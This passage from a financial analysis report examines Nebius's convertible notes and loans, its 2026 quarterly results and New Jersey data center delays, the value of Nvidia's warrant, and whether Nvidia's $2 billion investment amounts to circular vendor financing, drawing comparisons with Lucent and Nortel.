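| Yearly cost if nobody converts | 3.8% / 4.6% | 4.9% / 5.1% | 3.3% / 7.2% |

Nebius's yearly borrowing cost rose in March, by about a percentage point on the five-year notes and half a point on the seven-year notes. Nebius got higher conversion prices relative to its share price, so it gave away less of any future gain, but in exchange it agreed to larger repayments.

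Demand for the notes doesn't look stronger in March than in September either. Nebius increased the September sale by 38% from its original plan and the March sale by only 7%. In September the banks used all their options to buy more notes, while in March the bank running the sale bought none of the extra seven-year notes. The comparison is rough, because Nebius was asking for nearly twice as much in March and already had more debt, and market interest rates may have changed between the sales.

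By August, long-term borrowing clearly cost Nebius more. Part of the 7.2% pays investors for Nebius's right to redeem those notes from August 2028, 19 months before it can redeem the long notes it sold in March. Even so, it is hard to see that Nvidia's support has given Nebius a lasting discount on its borrowing.

Nvidia probably helped more through the share price. Nebius's shares rose from about $96.40 before Nvidia's announcement to $116.33 when the company priced the March notes. If Nebius had priced the notes at the old share price with the same percentage premiums, they would convert into about 28.8 million shares instead of 23.8 million, a difference of about 2% of the company. Around two thirds of the rise came on the day of Nvidia's announcement, and the rest came over the following days, when Nebius announced the Meta contract.

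Nebius's bank loans depend more on its customers than on Nvidia. In September 2025, Nebius expected Microsoft's creditworthiness to get it better terms on loans secured on their contract. The July 2026 loan was likewise secured on a customer contract, though the customer is unnamed. Its rate is lower than Citi's, even though it lasts more than four times as long and Citi has a claim on much more of the group. Banks seem to trust a contract with a strong customer more than they trust Nebius as a whole, even with Nvidia as a large investor.

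### Debt, dilution and the gap in 2027

Nebius had $14 billion of long-term debt at the end of September. The table shows how the separate borrowings add up to that figure, assuming that no holders converted their notes outside the August exchange.

| Debt | Borrowed | Repayment if nobody converts | Shares if everyone converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 notes still outstanding | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | 3.9m |
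| September 2025 notes | $3.2bn | $3.6bn | 22.8m |
| March 2026 notes | $4.3bn | $5.2bn | 23.8m |
| August 2026 notes | $5.8bn | $6.7bn | 18.1m |
| July 2026 secured loan | $0.8bn | $0.8bn | None |
| Total | $14.2bn | $16.5bn | 68.6m |

The Citi loan could take the amount borrowed to $17.7 billion.

If every holder converted, Nebius would issue 68.6 million shares, in addition to the 15.8 million from the August exchange and the 21.1 million under Nvidia's warrant. A shareholder with 1% of the company at the end of March would then own about 0.71%. Nvidia's stake would be about 6.2%, compared with the 8.1% it would have had on the March share count.

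Either noteholders convert their notes into shares, which dilutes existing shareholders, or Nebius has to repay them. At October's share price of $158.89, only the 2025 notes were worth converting. If the price stayed there, Nebius would issue few new shares but would have to repay $11.9 billion on the 2026 notes between 2030 and 2034.

The more urgent problem is paying for 2027. Nebius expects customers' advance payments and loans backed by investment-grade contracts to cover 75–85% of that year's capital expenditure, according to 金融界. ServerNews reports that the 75–85% also includes the company's own cash, which would make the forecast less ambitious. But after paying for the rest of 2026, Nebius may have only a couple of billion dollars left, even if it draws the whole Citi loan.

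At the midpoints of Nebius's ranges, the covered part is $34 billion, of which advance payments supply $18.5 billion. Nearly all of the remaining $15.5 billion would have to come from loans like the $775 million one in July, and Nebius would need about twenty more of that size in a single year. It has enough contracts to offer as security, but banks have to be willing to lend that much against GPUs, and Nebius has to deliver the capacity before customers start their regular payments.

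The remaining 15–25% comes to $6–11 billion. Repaying Citi could raise the amount Nebius needs to about $10–15 billion, compared with the $6.4–8 billion it lacked in February. Its business should supply part of that. At the third quarter's profit margin, the $12–13 billion of revenue it forecasts for 2027 would produce adjusted EBITDA of about $6 billion, though some of that revenue will come from customers who have already paid. Nebius would have to sell more notes, shares or other holdings to cover the rest, or build less.

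## Results, delays and the value of Nvidia's stake since March 2026

Nebius's revenue more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2026. But in November the company told investors that some of its data centers would open late, and its shares soon lost all their gains since Nvidia invested. The shares then partly recovered, and in early December Nvidia's warrant was worth about $2.4 billion, a fifth more than Nvidia had paid for it.

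### Three quarters of growth

The table combines the nine-month totals in Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* with the quarterly figures in EconoTimes' *Nebius Reports $980.8 Million in Q3 Revenue, Up 68% From Q2* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the second- and third-quarter figures.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
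|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $397m | $582m | $981m |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 74% | 47% | 68% |
| Adjusted EBITDA | About $130m | $236m | $466m |
| Adjusted EBITDA as a share of revenue | 33% | 41% | 47% |

Nvidia's money arrived three weeks before the end of the first quarter, too late to affect revenue for the period. Much of that quarter's growth probably came from Meta's first contract, which Nebius finished delivering in early February. In the second quarter revenue rose by another $185 million, but depreciation was still so high that Nebius made an operating loss of $176 million.

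Third-quarter revenue was $980.8 million, 571% higher than a year earlier and 8% above analysts' average forecast, according to 金融界. Adjusted EBITDA was $465.8 million, against a forecast of $357.4 million.

But about $325 million of the revenue was a one-time payment from a new partner arrangement, according to *Nebius Plans to Spend More Than $3 for Every $1 of Revenue* (Phillips, 2026). It came from the "asset-light" model that Nebius introduced in the summer. Without the payment, revenue was about $656 million, only 13% more than in the second quarter. It isn't clear how much of the payment was in analysts' forecasts. If none was, Nebius's ordinary revenue was 28% lower than they expected.

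The payment also distorts estimates of active power based on the quarter's total revenue. At $12 million a year per megawatt, revenue excluding the payment implies about 220 megawatts, compared with 330 if the payment is included. The lower figure is about 4% of the 5 gigawatts Nebius hopes to reach by 2030.

Nebius made an operating profit of $50.4 million in the third quarter but a net loss of $37.5 million. Interest cost it $112.5 million and persuading noteholders to convert early cost $49.5 million, though other items offset part of this. If more than about $50 million of the partner's payment was profit, Nebius would have made an operating loss without it.

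### What adjusted EBITDA leaves out

Nebius's adjusted EBITDA was $415 million higher than its operating profit in the third quarter. Most of the difference is presumably depreciation. Companies often justify leaving depreciation out by saying that it uses no cash. That argument is weak for a neocloud, which has to keep buying new chips to stay in business.

Adjusted EBITDA can be misleading, as the 100-megawatt example from the start of the report shows. With a fifth of its GPUs idle and a four-year chip life, the site would each year have adjusted EBITDA of $800 million and still lose $40 million before interest. Over four years, that EBITDA would total $3.2 billion, just enough to replace the GPUs, with nothing left to pay for the building or the interest on any loans.

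Adjusted EBITDA still shows that Nebius's rents clearly cover the daily cost of running its data centers. It is harder to tell whether the business is becoming more profitable, because nobody outside the company knows what the partner arrangement cost to provide. If the whole $325 million was profit, the rest of the business had a margin of only 21%. If it instead kept the second quarter's margin of 41%, the payment contributed about $200 million of the third quarter's adjusted EBITDA. Nebius's revenue forecast for 2027 would produce about $5 billion of adjusted EBITDA at a 41% margin and about $6 billion at the third quarter's margin.

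Nebius raised the assumed life of its servers from four years to five at the start of 2026, and it seems to have kept that figure. According to ServerNews, the company aims to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027, a target that assumes its computing equipment lasts five years.

That assumption could decide whether Nebius meets the target. If Nebius had $40 billion of computing equipment in use by then, depreciation would be $2 billion a quarter over five years or $2.5 billion over four. A quarter that broke even with five-year depreciation would show a $500 million loss with four-year depreciation.

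### Why the New Jersey site is late

The most important delay is at Vineland, New Jersey, a site that Nebius uses to supply Microsoft but doesn't control. The developer DataOne builds and powers the site and leases it to Nebius, according to Scott (2026) in *Federal Lawsuit Over Generators Puts Nebius Group's $17.4 Billion Microsoft Deal At Risk*.

The problem is electricity. ServerNews reported that DataOne planned to power the site with its own generators but had trouble getting permits for them. In September regulators fined it $1 million for running generators without the necessary permits. DataOne is replacing them with 328 megawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Getting approval for the switch caused further delays. DataOne has started to retire some of the temporary generators, and in early December the fuel cells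 were only partly in operation.

Investors had some warning in August, when the investment bank D.A. Davidson cut its target for Nebius's share price from $250 to $175 because of construction delays at Vineland (Prior, 2026, *DA Davidson Slashes Nebius Group Stock Price Target By 30%*). Nebius maintained that month that the site was on schedule. On 12 November it told shareholders that it would deliver Microsoft's remaining capacity in the second quarter of 2027. Some capacity that Nebius leases from other landlords has also been delayed until the first half of that year.

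Scott reports that the last of Microsoft's capacity must be running by the end of June 2027, so Nebius's new schedule leaves almost no room for another delay. *Nebius-Aktie knickt nach Kurssprung ein* (2026) reports that analysts at Rosenblatt, a brokerage, considered the delay minor and kept their "buy" rating. The article also warns that a risk remains because of a clause in the Microsoft contract, probably the one that lets Microsoft cancel capacity that arrives too late.

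On 2 December, residents of Vineland sued Microsoft, Nebius and DataOne over noise, vibration and pollution from 62 gas generators at the site. Scott's headline seems to overstate the risk by applying it to the whole $17.4 billion contract. DataOne already plans to replace the generators with fuel cells, so a court order against the generators would do serious damage only if it came before the fuel cells were ready. But the residents may also challenge the fuel cells' permits, and even a few months' delay could make Nebius miss the June deadline.

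Nebius owns most of its data center space, so it usually doesn't depend on a landlord in this way. But company-owned sites can also open late. IREN, another Microsoft supplier, controls the power at its own sites and is also behind schedule, because its customer requested a design change and there were problems with the timing of supplies. ServerNews reports that 30–50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 could slip into 2027 or later because of power shortages and other problems.

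### A weaker forecast for 2026

Because of the delays, Nebius told investors to expect 2026 revenue at the low end of its $3.0–3.4 billion range. On the same day, it raised its spending plan for the year to about $27 billion.

The Vineland delay would roughly account for the lower forecast. Microsoft pays an estimated $11.6 million a year per megawatt, so a shortfall of 140 megawatts in the last three months of 2026 would cost Nebius about $400 million, the full width of the forecast range.

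The $3.0 billion of revenue includes the $325 million from the partner. Without that payment, the year's revenue would be about $2.7 billion, below the bottom of the range Nebius set in February. Its original plan probably didn't include the payment, because Nebius introduced these partnerships months later.

To reach $3.0 billion, Nebius needs about $1.04 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter. That is 6% more than its third-quarter revenue, or 58% more if the partner's payment is excluded from the third quarter. Four more sites started earning revenue in the third quarter, and they should add more in the fourth, since a site that opened in September contributed very little to the third.

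The forecast also makes Nebius's older goal of $7–9 billion in run-rate revenue by the end of 2026 look out of reach. The bottom of that range requires $583 million of revenue in December. Nebius's ordinary revenue averaged about $219 million a month in the third quarter. To meet both the forecast and the goal, it would have to stay nearly flat in October and November and then more than double in December.

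Demand seems to have held up despite the delays. Nebius has signed contracts worth more than $12 billion since the start of July and says the contracts affected by the delays remain in force. The revenue it still has to earn under existing contracts rose from $37.5 billion at the end of June to $38.7 billion at the end of September. That $1.2 billion increase is much smaller than the value of the new contracts, so Nebius probably signed most of them after September or doesn't yet count them in full.

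### What Nvidia's warrant is worth

The warrant's value moves with Nebius's share price, so the table shows that price multiplied by the warrant's 21,065,936 shares. The November prices up to the 16th come from Phillips and 金融界's *AI算力需求强劲难掩数据中心交付延迟风险* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the warrant | Against Nvidia's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March, price Nvidia paid | $94.94 | $2.00bn | |
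| 17 March | $116.33 | $2.45bn | +23% |
| 18 June, highest close | $286.69 | $6.04bn | +202% |
| August, pricing of the convertible notes | $223.90 | $4.72bn | +136% |
| October, announcement of the Citi loan | $158.89 | $3.35bn | +67% |
| 11 November, before the results | $154.69 | $3.26bn | +63% |
| 12 November | $128.64 | $2.71bn | +35% |
| 16 November | $107.13 | $2.26bn | +13% |
| About 25 November | About $92 | $1.94bn | –3% |
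| 3 December, late in the day | $113.47 | $2.39bn | +20% |

The late-November price of about $92 is an estimate, based on the 3 December price of $113.47 and the 23% gain over five trading days reported in EconoTimes' *Nebius Shares Gain 11% Thursday as Five-Day Advance Hits 23%* (2026). Nvidia's stake was therefore briefly worth less than Nvidia paid. On 3 December it was worth about $390 million more than Nvidia paid, though the shares were slipping again the next day. A 16% fall from the 3 December price, about what the shares lost on 12 November alone, would bring them back to the price Nvidia paid.

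Nvidia has done much better on the shares it bought in December 2024. They cost $25 million and were worth about $135 million on 3 December. Together, the two investments cost Nvidia $2.03 billion and, if it still held both in full, were worth $2.53 billion that day.

Nvidia couldn't sell in June, when the warrant was worth three times its cost, because the lock-up ran until 11 September. It could have sold in October for a gain of up to $1.3 billion, though selling 21 million shares would probably have pushed the price down. Some other investors did sell their stakes, including Soros Fund Management, which held 310,000 Nebius shares at the end of June and none at the end of September.

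These gains and losses matter little to Nvidia, whose data center business averaged nearly $1.2 billion in revenue a day in the quarter that ended in October. If the warrant became worthless, its loss would equal less than two days of that revenue.

The share price matters much more to Nebius than to Nvidia. With hindsight, Nebius sold its shares to Nvidia cheaply. At June's highest closing price, it could have raised $2 billion by issuing 7 million shares instead of 21 million. But it needed money in March, and Nvidia's support was one reason the price rose.

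The fall in Nebius's share price since June has made it more likely that the company will have to repay its debts in cash. Holders of the September 2025 convertible notes can exchange them for shares at about $139 each, which was attractive in October but is not with the shares at $113.47. If the price stayed there, Nebius would have to repay about $3.6 billion on those notes, on top of the $11.9 billion due on its 2026 notes.

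### Why the shares fell

Nebius's shares lost 46% between June's highest close and the day before the third-quarter results, so the November news explains only part of the fall. They were already down 22% when Nebius priced its convertible notes in August. That early decline is hard to attribute to the wider market, because a large fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, an index of big Nasdaq companies, didn't begin its autumn fall until 6 October. Investors may have worried about Vineland or Nebius's borrowing, or decided that the price had risen too far.

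The wider market did affect the value of Nvidia's stake in October and November. The Nasdaq-100 fund fell 19.9% between 6 October and 20 November. Shares in heavily indebted AI companies, including CoreWeave and Oracle, also fell on expectations of higher US interest rates, according to ServerNews. Higher rates are especially bad for companies like Nebius that plan to borrow heavily. Neocloud shares also fell later on news that Microsoft had cut its capital expenditure forecast for the year by $5 billion and that its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had said delays at neoclouds had reduced its spending.

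Nebius's own news had its clearest effect on the shares on 12 November, when the company reported results and the shares fell 17%. They lost another 10% on Friday and 7.6% on Monday, for a total drop of about $48 a share. Analysts blamed the spending plans rather than a lack of demand, according to a Barron's report cited by Phillips.

Monday's fall looks less specific to Nebius, because CoreWeave's shares fell 6.1% the same day. Phillips links the selling of AI shares to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the previous week. Huang's departure could hurt Nebius more than most companies, since Nvidia is its main supplier and a large investor, and a new chief executive might be less willing to fund customers. But the resignation came in the same week as Nebius's results, so it's impossible to tell from share prices alone how much damage each did.

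The cause of the further 14% fall between 16 November and about 25 November is less clear. Nvidia reported on 17 November that its revenue had doubled, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, reached its low on 20 November. Nebius's shares were still below Nvidia's purchase price several days later. Both their fall and their subsequent rise were much faster than the market's.

Analysts disagree widely about what Nebius is worth. After the results, D.A. Davidson set its price target at $125 a share, Morgan Stanley kept its target at $144, and Citi, which had just lent the company money, cut its target to $215. Morgan Stanley cited construction delays and the difficulty of financing so much spending, though it thought demand for computing was still strong.

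Nasdaq will decide on 11 December whether Nebius stays in the Nasdaq-100, the next event that could move the shares. If Nebius is removed, funds that track the index will have to sell their Nebius shares. Nebius's fourth-quarter results, due around February, will show whether the late sites have started to catch up.

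## Whether Nvidia is financing its own sales

Nvidia is financing some of its own sales to Nebius, but probably no more than about an eighth of what Nebius is spending on Nvidia's equipment in 2026. Vendor financing, in which a seller lends to or invests in a customer who can use the money to buy from the seller, is old and often harmless. Carmakers, for example, lend people money to buy cars. The practice becomes dangerous when customers have no other way to pay, or when investors mistake the resulting sales for independent demand.

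The complaint that Nvidia finances its own sales predates the Nebius deal. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling the resulting data centers with Nvidia chips. A month later, almost every article about a possible AI bust mentioned such "circular" deals, according to *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025). When Nvidia invested in Nebius, Bloomberg Law said Nvidia was continuing to "pour money into companies that buy its chips".

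### Following one dollar

Nebius can mix Nvidia's $2 billion with its other cash, so nobody outside the company can trace a particular dollar. But if Nebius spends the money in the same proportions as it spends on a whole data center, about 1 cent of each dollar goes to land and power, 19 cents to the building and 80 cents to GPUs and servers. The building money goes to construction firms and makers of transformers, batteries and cooling equipment.

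Other suppliers get some of the 80 cents. Nvidia's part is 58 cents at the low end of Jensen Huang's estimate, so Nvidia gets back between 58 and 80 cents as revenue.

Nvidia keeps only part of that revenue. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so about 25% of its revenue went on making the products. That leaves 43–60 cents before research, salaries and tax. Nvidia still has its right to Nebius shares, which were worth about a dollar when it bought them.

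If a dollar of Nvidia's investment leads to a sale it wouldn't otherwise have made, Nvidia has in effect paid 40–57 cents for a dollar's worth of Nebius shares. If Nebius would have bought the same chips anyway, Nvidia has paid the full dollar.

How soon the money could return to Nvidia depends on what Nebius buys. A dollar spent on GPUs for a finished building could reach Nvidia within a few months. Nebius also planned to use the money for data centers on new sites, where the builders get paid first and the GPUs may come two years later.

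By then Nebius would need a lot of other money for the chips, because each dollar spent on land and buildings makes room for four dollars of GPUs and servers. If Nebius spent all $2 billion on sites and buildings, none of it would return directly to Nvidia, but Nebius would have space for $8 billion of GPUs and servers. That would include about $5.8 billion of Nvidia's equipment, at the low end of Huang's range for Nvidia's share. So Nvidia could gain more from a dollar Nebius spends on construction than from one it spends on Nvidia's chips, provided that someone else pays for the chips.

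Nebius probably spent the money quickly. Its capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was about $8 billion, so it was spending the equivalent of Nvidia's investment about every six weeks.

### How large the loop is

Nebius hasn't published how much it spends with Nvidia, so any estimate depends on assumptions. It plans about $27 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. If 58–80% of that goes to Nvidia, Nebius is buying $16–22 billion of Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia's $2 billion investment equals 9–13% of those purchases.

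This estimate could be too low, because a company expanding this fast spends heavily on land and buildings before it fills them with GPUs. If Nvidia's share of the 2026 spending were only 40%, Nebius's purchases from Nvidia would be about $11 billion, and Nvidia's investment would equal 19% of them. The estimate could also be too high, because it counts the whole $2 billion, and only $1.2–1.6 billion of that would return to Nvidia if Nebius spent it in the usual proportions.

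If Nebius reaches its goal of 5 gigawatts by 2030, it would buy $117–175 billion of Nvidia equipment, depending on the cost per gigawatt. Nvidia's $2 billion investment would be a larger share of that spending if Nebius expanded less, about 3–4% at 2 gigawatts.

Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended in July and $115.8 billion in the next one. Doubling the total for those six months gives a yearly rate of $424 billion.

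| Nvidia's $2 billion compared with | Estimated amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius's purchases from Nvidia in 2026 | $16–22bn | 9–13% |
| Nebius's purchases from Nvidia up to 2030 | $117–175bn | 1–2% |
| Nvidia's yearly revenue | $424bn | 0.5% |

The loop would be larger if Nvidia's investment persuaded others to lend Nebius money they would otherwise have refused. If each dollar from Nvidia brought in two more, Nebius would have an extra $6 billion to spend, and $3.5–4.8 billion of it would go to Nvidia, or about 1% of Nvidia's yearly revenue. An effect that strong seems unlikely, because Nebius's convertible notes cost it more just after Nvidia's investment than six months before.

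None of these figures is large enough to explain Nvidia's growth. Its quarterly revenue rose by almost $59 billion in a year. Nebius's purchases, however funded, equal only about 4–5% of Nvidia's revenue, so Nvidia would still have grown a great deal if Nebius had bought nothing.

### Whether the sales are real

Critics of circular financing often combine three separate claims: that the sales are not real, that the investments create demand for chips, and that Nvidia and its customers will get into financial trouble together. One of these claims can easily be true of a deal even if the other two are false.

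Sales are fake, or close to it, when two companies pass money back and forth for goods that nobody needs. In Nvidia's case, the signs would be GPUs sitting in warehouses, a secret right to return them, or a promise by Nvidia to pay for them later. Michael Burry made a related accusation in November 2025, when he wrote that suppliers were funding almost all of the AI industry's customers and that demand from end users was tiny.

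The idea that Nvidia is financing its own sales doesn't fit Nebius well. Nvidia supplied only about a tenth of the money Nebius raised in the first nine months of 2026. Meta has been using its first block of capacity since February. Nebius also got higher prices for older GPUs in the spring, which would be hard if most of its chips were idle.

The $775 million loan in July is also useful evidence. The banks lent against GPUs that were already running and a customer contract they could read. They had strong reason to check that both were real, because they would lose their own money if either wasn't.

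secwatch.observer lists Nebius among the five cloud providers to which Nvidia was shipping its Vera Rubin systems in November, along with Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Neither Nvidia nor Nebius has announced that Nvidia promised to rent back unsold capacity. Nebius got that kind of protection from Meta, which doesn't profit from selling the chips.

The evidence is still incomplete because Nebius doesn't regularly publish how many GPUs it owns or how many are idle, and its full agreement with Nvidia is private. The delays in New Jersey could leave some chips waiting for electricity, but those would be real chips that Nebius had bought too early. SEC enforcement staff are examining possible accounting issues at Nvidia, according to AiSeek's *Nvidia shares fall more than 14% in a day* (2026), a summary based partly on Reuters reporting. The inquiry's subject is unclear, and nothing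 public connects it to Nebius.

### Whether the investment created demand

A sale can be real even if it would not have happened unless the seller paid for part of it. The Next Web reported that critics suspect Nvidia's investments are a form of "structural demand management", meaning that Nvidia uses them to keep orders coming. Jim Chanos, an investor best known for betting against the energy company Enron before its collapse, said in 2025 that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips.

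Nebius made an operating loss in 2025, and in February 2026 it was $6.4–8 billion short of the money it needed for that year's plan. In *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius*, the investment research site IO Fund sees red flags in this sort of funding because neoclouds lack the cash flow of the big technology companies. A supplier's money could make the most difference to a company that is short of cash.

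The companies gave a different explanation in their joint announcement, writing that the investment reflected Nvidia's "confidence in Nebius's business". Any investor would say that, and it doesn't rule out wanting to sell more chips. *NVIDIA, A Little Bit of Money In*, from Greg Collins's newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), points out that Huang has described the mechanism on stage at a Goldman event, so Nvidia has been fairly open about it.

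Whether Nvidia is financing its own sales depends on what Nebius would have bought without the $2 billion. Nebius was already spending heavily on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web reports that it made $2.1 billion in capital expenditures to secure H200 and Blackwell GPUs in the last quarter of 2025, when Nvidia owned only about 0.5% of the company. Nebius also published its $16–20 billion spending plan for 2026 a month before the deal. This evidence is imperfect because executives may already have been negotiating with Nvidia and counting on its money.

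Nebius could probably have raised the $2 billion elsewhere. Less than a week after Nvidia invested, Nebius sold more than $4 billion of convertible notes. Nvidia had also paid close to the market price, so a public share sale like the one in September 2025 would probably have raised nearly as much. A public sale might have required a discount of several percent and would have lacked Nvidia's endorsement, but it would very likely have succeeded.

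Nvidia's investment added perhaps $1.2–1.6 billion to its sales if Nebius could not have raised any of the money elsewhere, and almost nothing if Nebius could have raised all of it. The true figure is probably much closer to zero. The investment may have helped Nebius order some GPUs a few months sooner, since Nebius had a lot to raise and getting the same amount from others would have taken time.

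The GPU shortage also complicates the critics' argument. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, an extra order from Nebius mostly takes chips away from another buyer. Nvidia gains little extra revenue, though it relies less on the hyperscalers for sales.

This could change as Nvidia makes more chips. secwatch.observer reported that Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy components and manufacturing capacity, had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. If Nvidia ends up with more chips than its customers can afford, its investments will matter much more for its sales. Signs of this would be neoclouds buying GPUs without customers for them, or needing new investment from Nvidia before each large order. Nebius did neither in 2026, as far as the public record shows. It has been getting larger advance payments from customers, and its plan for 2027 doesn't mention more money from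 Nvidia.

### Whether Nvidia and Nebius would fall together

If demand for AI computing fell, Nebius would almost certainly sign fewer contracts and order fewer GPUs, and Nvidia would lose sales while its Nebius investment lost value. In *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, the Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar (2026) compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower and asks what would happen if it collapsed.

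But most of this link comes from ordinary trade. Nebius plans capital expenditure of $40–45 billion in 2027, of which $23–36 billion might go to Nvidia. If Nebius canceled all of that spending and Nvidia couldn't find other buyers, Nvidia would lose sales worth about ten times its $2.4 billion warrant. It would lose the same sales even if it had never invested. It would also still owe its suppliers for whatever it had ordered, and those commitments come to almost a year's revenue.

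The investment does create one new risk to Nebius's funding, because Nvidia is free to sell its warrant or the shares it can get with it. If Nvidia sold them quickly, it would push down Nebius's share price and suggest to lenders that Nebius's main supplier had lost faith in the company. Nebius could then run short of money, because it relies on convertible notes, which are harder to sell when investors expect the shares to fall.

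In November, Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% in one day and were then more than 48% below their October peak, according to AiSeek. Nebius's shares briefly fell below the price Nvidia had paid. This shows that the two stocks can fall at the same time, but not that the investment was the reason, since both companies had bad news of their own and other AI shares were falling too.

### The Bank of England's warning

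The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is the most authoritative support for the worry about a shared fall. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system, wrote that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thought this was deepening the links between parts of the global financial system, making trouble in one increasingly likely to spread to another.

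The AI industry is borrowing far larger sums than any involved at Nebius. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and data center operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

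The Bank is especially concerned about money that companies raise through special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to hold a project and its debts. Hyperscalers often support these vehicles with leases, purchase agreements and backstops. A hyperscaler's balance sheet may not show how much the company has promised to pay if a project goes wrong.

Parts of Nebius's funding fit this description, including the July loan to two subsidiaries and Meta's backstop. Nvidia's warrant is one of the simpler parts and adds no debt. A regulator following the Bank's reasoning would probably worry more about Nebius's $14 billion of long-term debt than about Nvidia's $2 billion.

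The Bank wrote that AI investment had supported economic growth and that the recent market swings had done little damage elsewhere. It didn't predict a crash, but it argued that a much larger shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses.

### Whether Meta and Microsoft are outside the loop

The best argument against the claim that Nvidia is financing its own sales is that most of Nebius's customers pay with money that didn't come from Nvidia. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia wrote that the companies it invests in earn most of their revenue from customers other than Nvidia. This is clearly true of Nebius, because Meta and Microsoft have firmly committed to pay it $32.4 billion, about sixteen times what Nvidia invested.

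Meta and Microsoft can afford to pay Nebius without Nvidia's help. Meta's firm contracts with Nebius average $3 billion a year, about 2% of the capital expenditure Meta plans for 2026. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, and Microsoft makes most of its money from software and cloud services.

However, Microsoft rents out much of its AI capacity, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Nvidia has since invested $30 billion in OpenAI. Some of Nvidia's money could therefore go from OpenAI to Microsoft, then to Nebius and back to Nvidia. It isn't public whose work Microsoft runs on Nebius's GPUs, so nobody outside these companies can say how much money takes that route, if any does.

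The criticism that Nvidia is financing its own sales fits two of Nebius's newer customers quite well. Nvidia has invested in both Cohere and Reflection AI, which signed large contracts with Nebius in the second quarter of 2026. If their contracts are of average size for the large ones signed that quarter, they are worth a little over $2 billion together, or roughly 5% of Nebius's customer commitments.

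The Bank of England is also worried about the hyperscalers' own commitments. It estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have just over $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). This is what the companies could have to pay, not what they are expected to lose. Meta's and Microsoft's firm commitments to Nebius are less than 1% of that total, but these companies have made similar promises to many suppliers and will have to meet them all at once.

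Meta's and Microsoft's spending on AI also has to pay off eventually. If it doesn't, their contracts will protect Nebius much more than Nvidia. Suppose Meta and Microsoft decide in 2028 that AI is earning them too little. They would still owe Nebius about $6.5 billion a year, mostly until the early 2030s, and Nebius could use that money to repay its lenders. But with no new contracts to fill, Nebius would stop buying GPUs almost immediately. It would already have paid Nvidia for the old chips, and Nvidia has no claim on the monthly payments from Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia's sales to Nebius could therefore fall close to zero while Nebius's revenue held up.

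Nebius's outside customers are therefore strong evidence that Nvidia's present sales to Nebius are genuine, but much weaker evidence that the sales will last. That depends on whether Meta and Microsoft earn enough from AI to keep expanding.

### The comparison with Lucent and Nortel

Critics often compare Nvidia with the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel. After the United States opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, dozens of new carriers started building networks. Many were too risky for banks, so Lucent and Nortel lent them money to buy equipment. Both companies reported fast-growing sales, partly to customers who could pay only with those loans.

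By 2000, Lucent had provided or promised about $8 billion of customer financing, and Nortel about $3 billion. The table compares these sums with each company's revenue. Its last row adds Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and CoreWeave, and the maximum it has said it will invest in the AI developer Anthropic.

| Supplier | Financing for customers | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | About $8bn | About 24% |
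| Nortel, 2000 | About $3bn | About 10% |
| Nvidia, in Nebius alone | $2bn | 0.5% |
| Nvidia, in OpenAI, Anthropic, CoreWeave and Nebius | Up to $44bn | About 10% |

The Nebius investment is tiny by the standards of telecom financing in 2000, but adding Nvidia's larger investments brings the total to about Nortel's level. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia is spreading these investments over more than one year and not all of the money will be spent on its chips. Still, the small size of the Nebius investment alone is not a good reason to dismiss the telecom comparison.

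The telecom lending failed because the new carriers had borrowed heavily to build networks that attracted too few paying customers. When investors stopped lending in 2000 and 2001, carriers that needed new loans to repay old ones went bankrupt. The suppliers lost money on the loans, but they lost more from the drop in orders. Lucent's revenue fell by more than half in two years and Nortel's by more than 60%. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

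Lucent's lending to its customer Winstar shows how vendor financing can inflate a supplier's sales. In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend Winstar up to $2 billion to build a wireless network. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, soon after Lucent refused to lend it more. A US court later found that Lucent had used its power over Winstar to make the company buy equipment long before it needed any, so that Lucent could report higher revenue. The court ordered Lucent to return about $188 million in loan repayments.

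All three charges against circular financing were true at Winstar. Some of the sales served no real purpose, Lucent's loans created demand, and both companies suffered when the lending stopped. Nothing similar has emerged at Nebius, which has more customers than it can serve.

Nvidia answered the Lucent comparison in its November 2025 memo, writing that it doesn't rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue. Its customers generally pay within a couple of months. The Nebius deal supports this answer, because even on the high estimate, Nvidia's investment pays for 19% of what Nebius buys from it.

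Nvidia's investment also differs from the loans to telephone carriers because it is equity. Nebius has no payments to make on it, so it can't go bankrupt by missing one, as a carrier could. Nebius already has the whole $2 billion, so Nvidia can't threaten to withhold it, as Lucent could with Winstar's next loan. Nvidia's power over Nebius comes from its scarce chips, and it would have that power even if it owned no shares.

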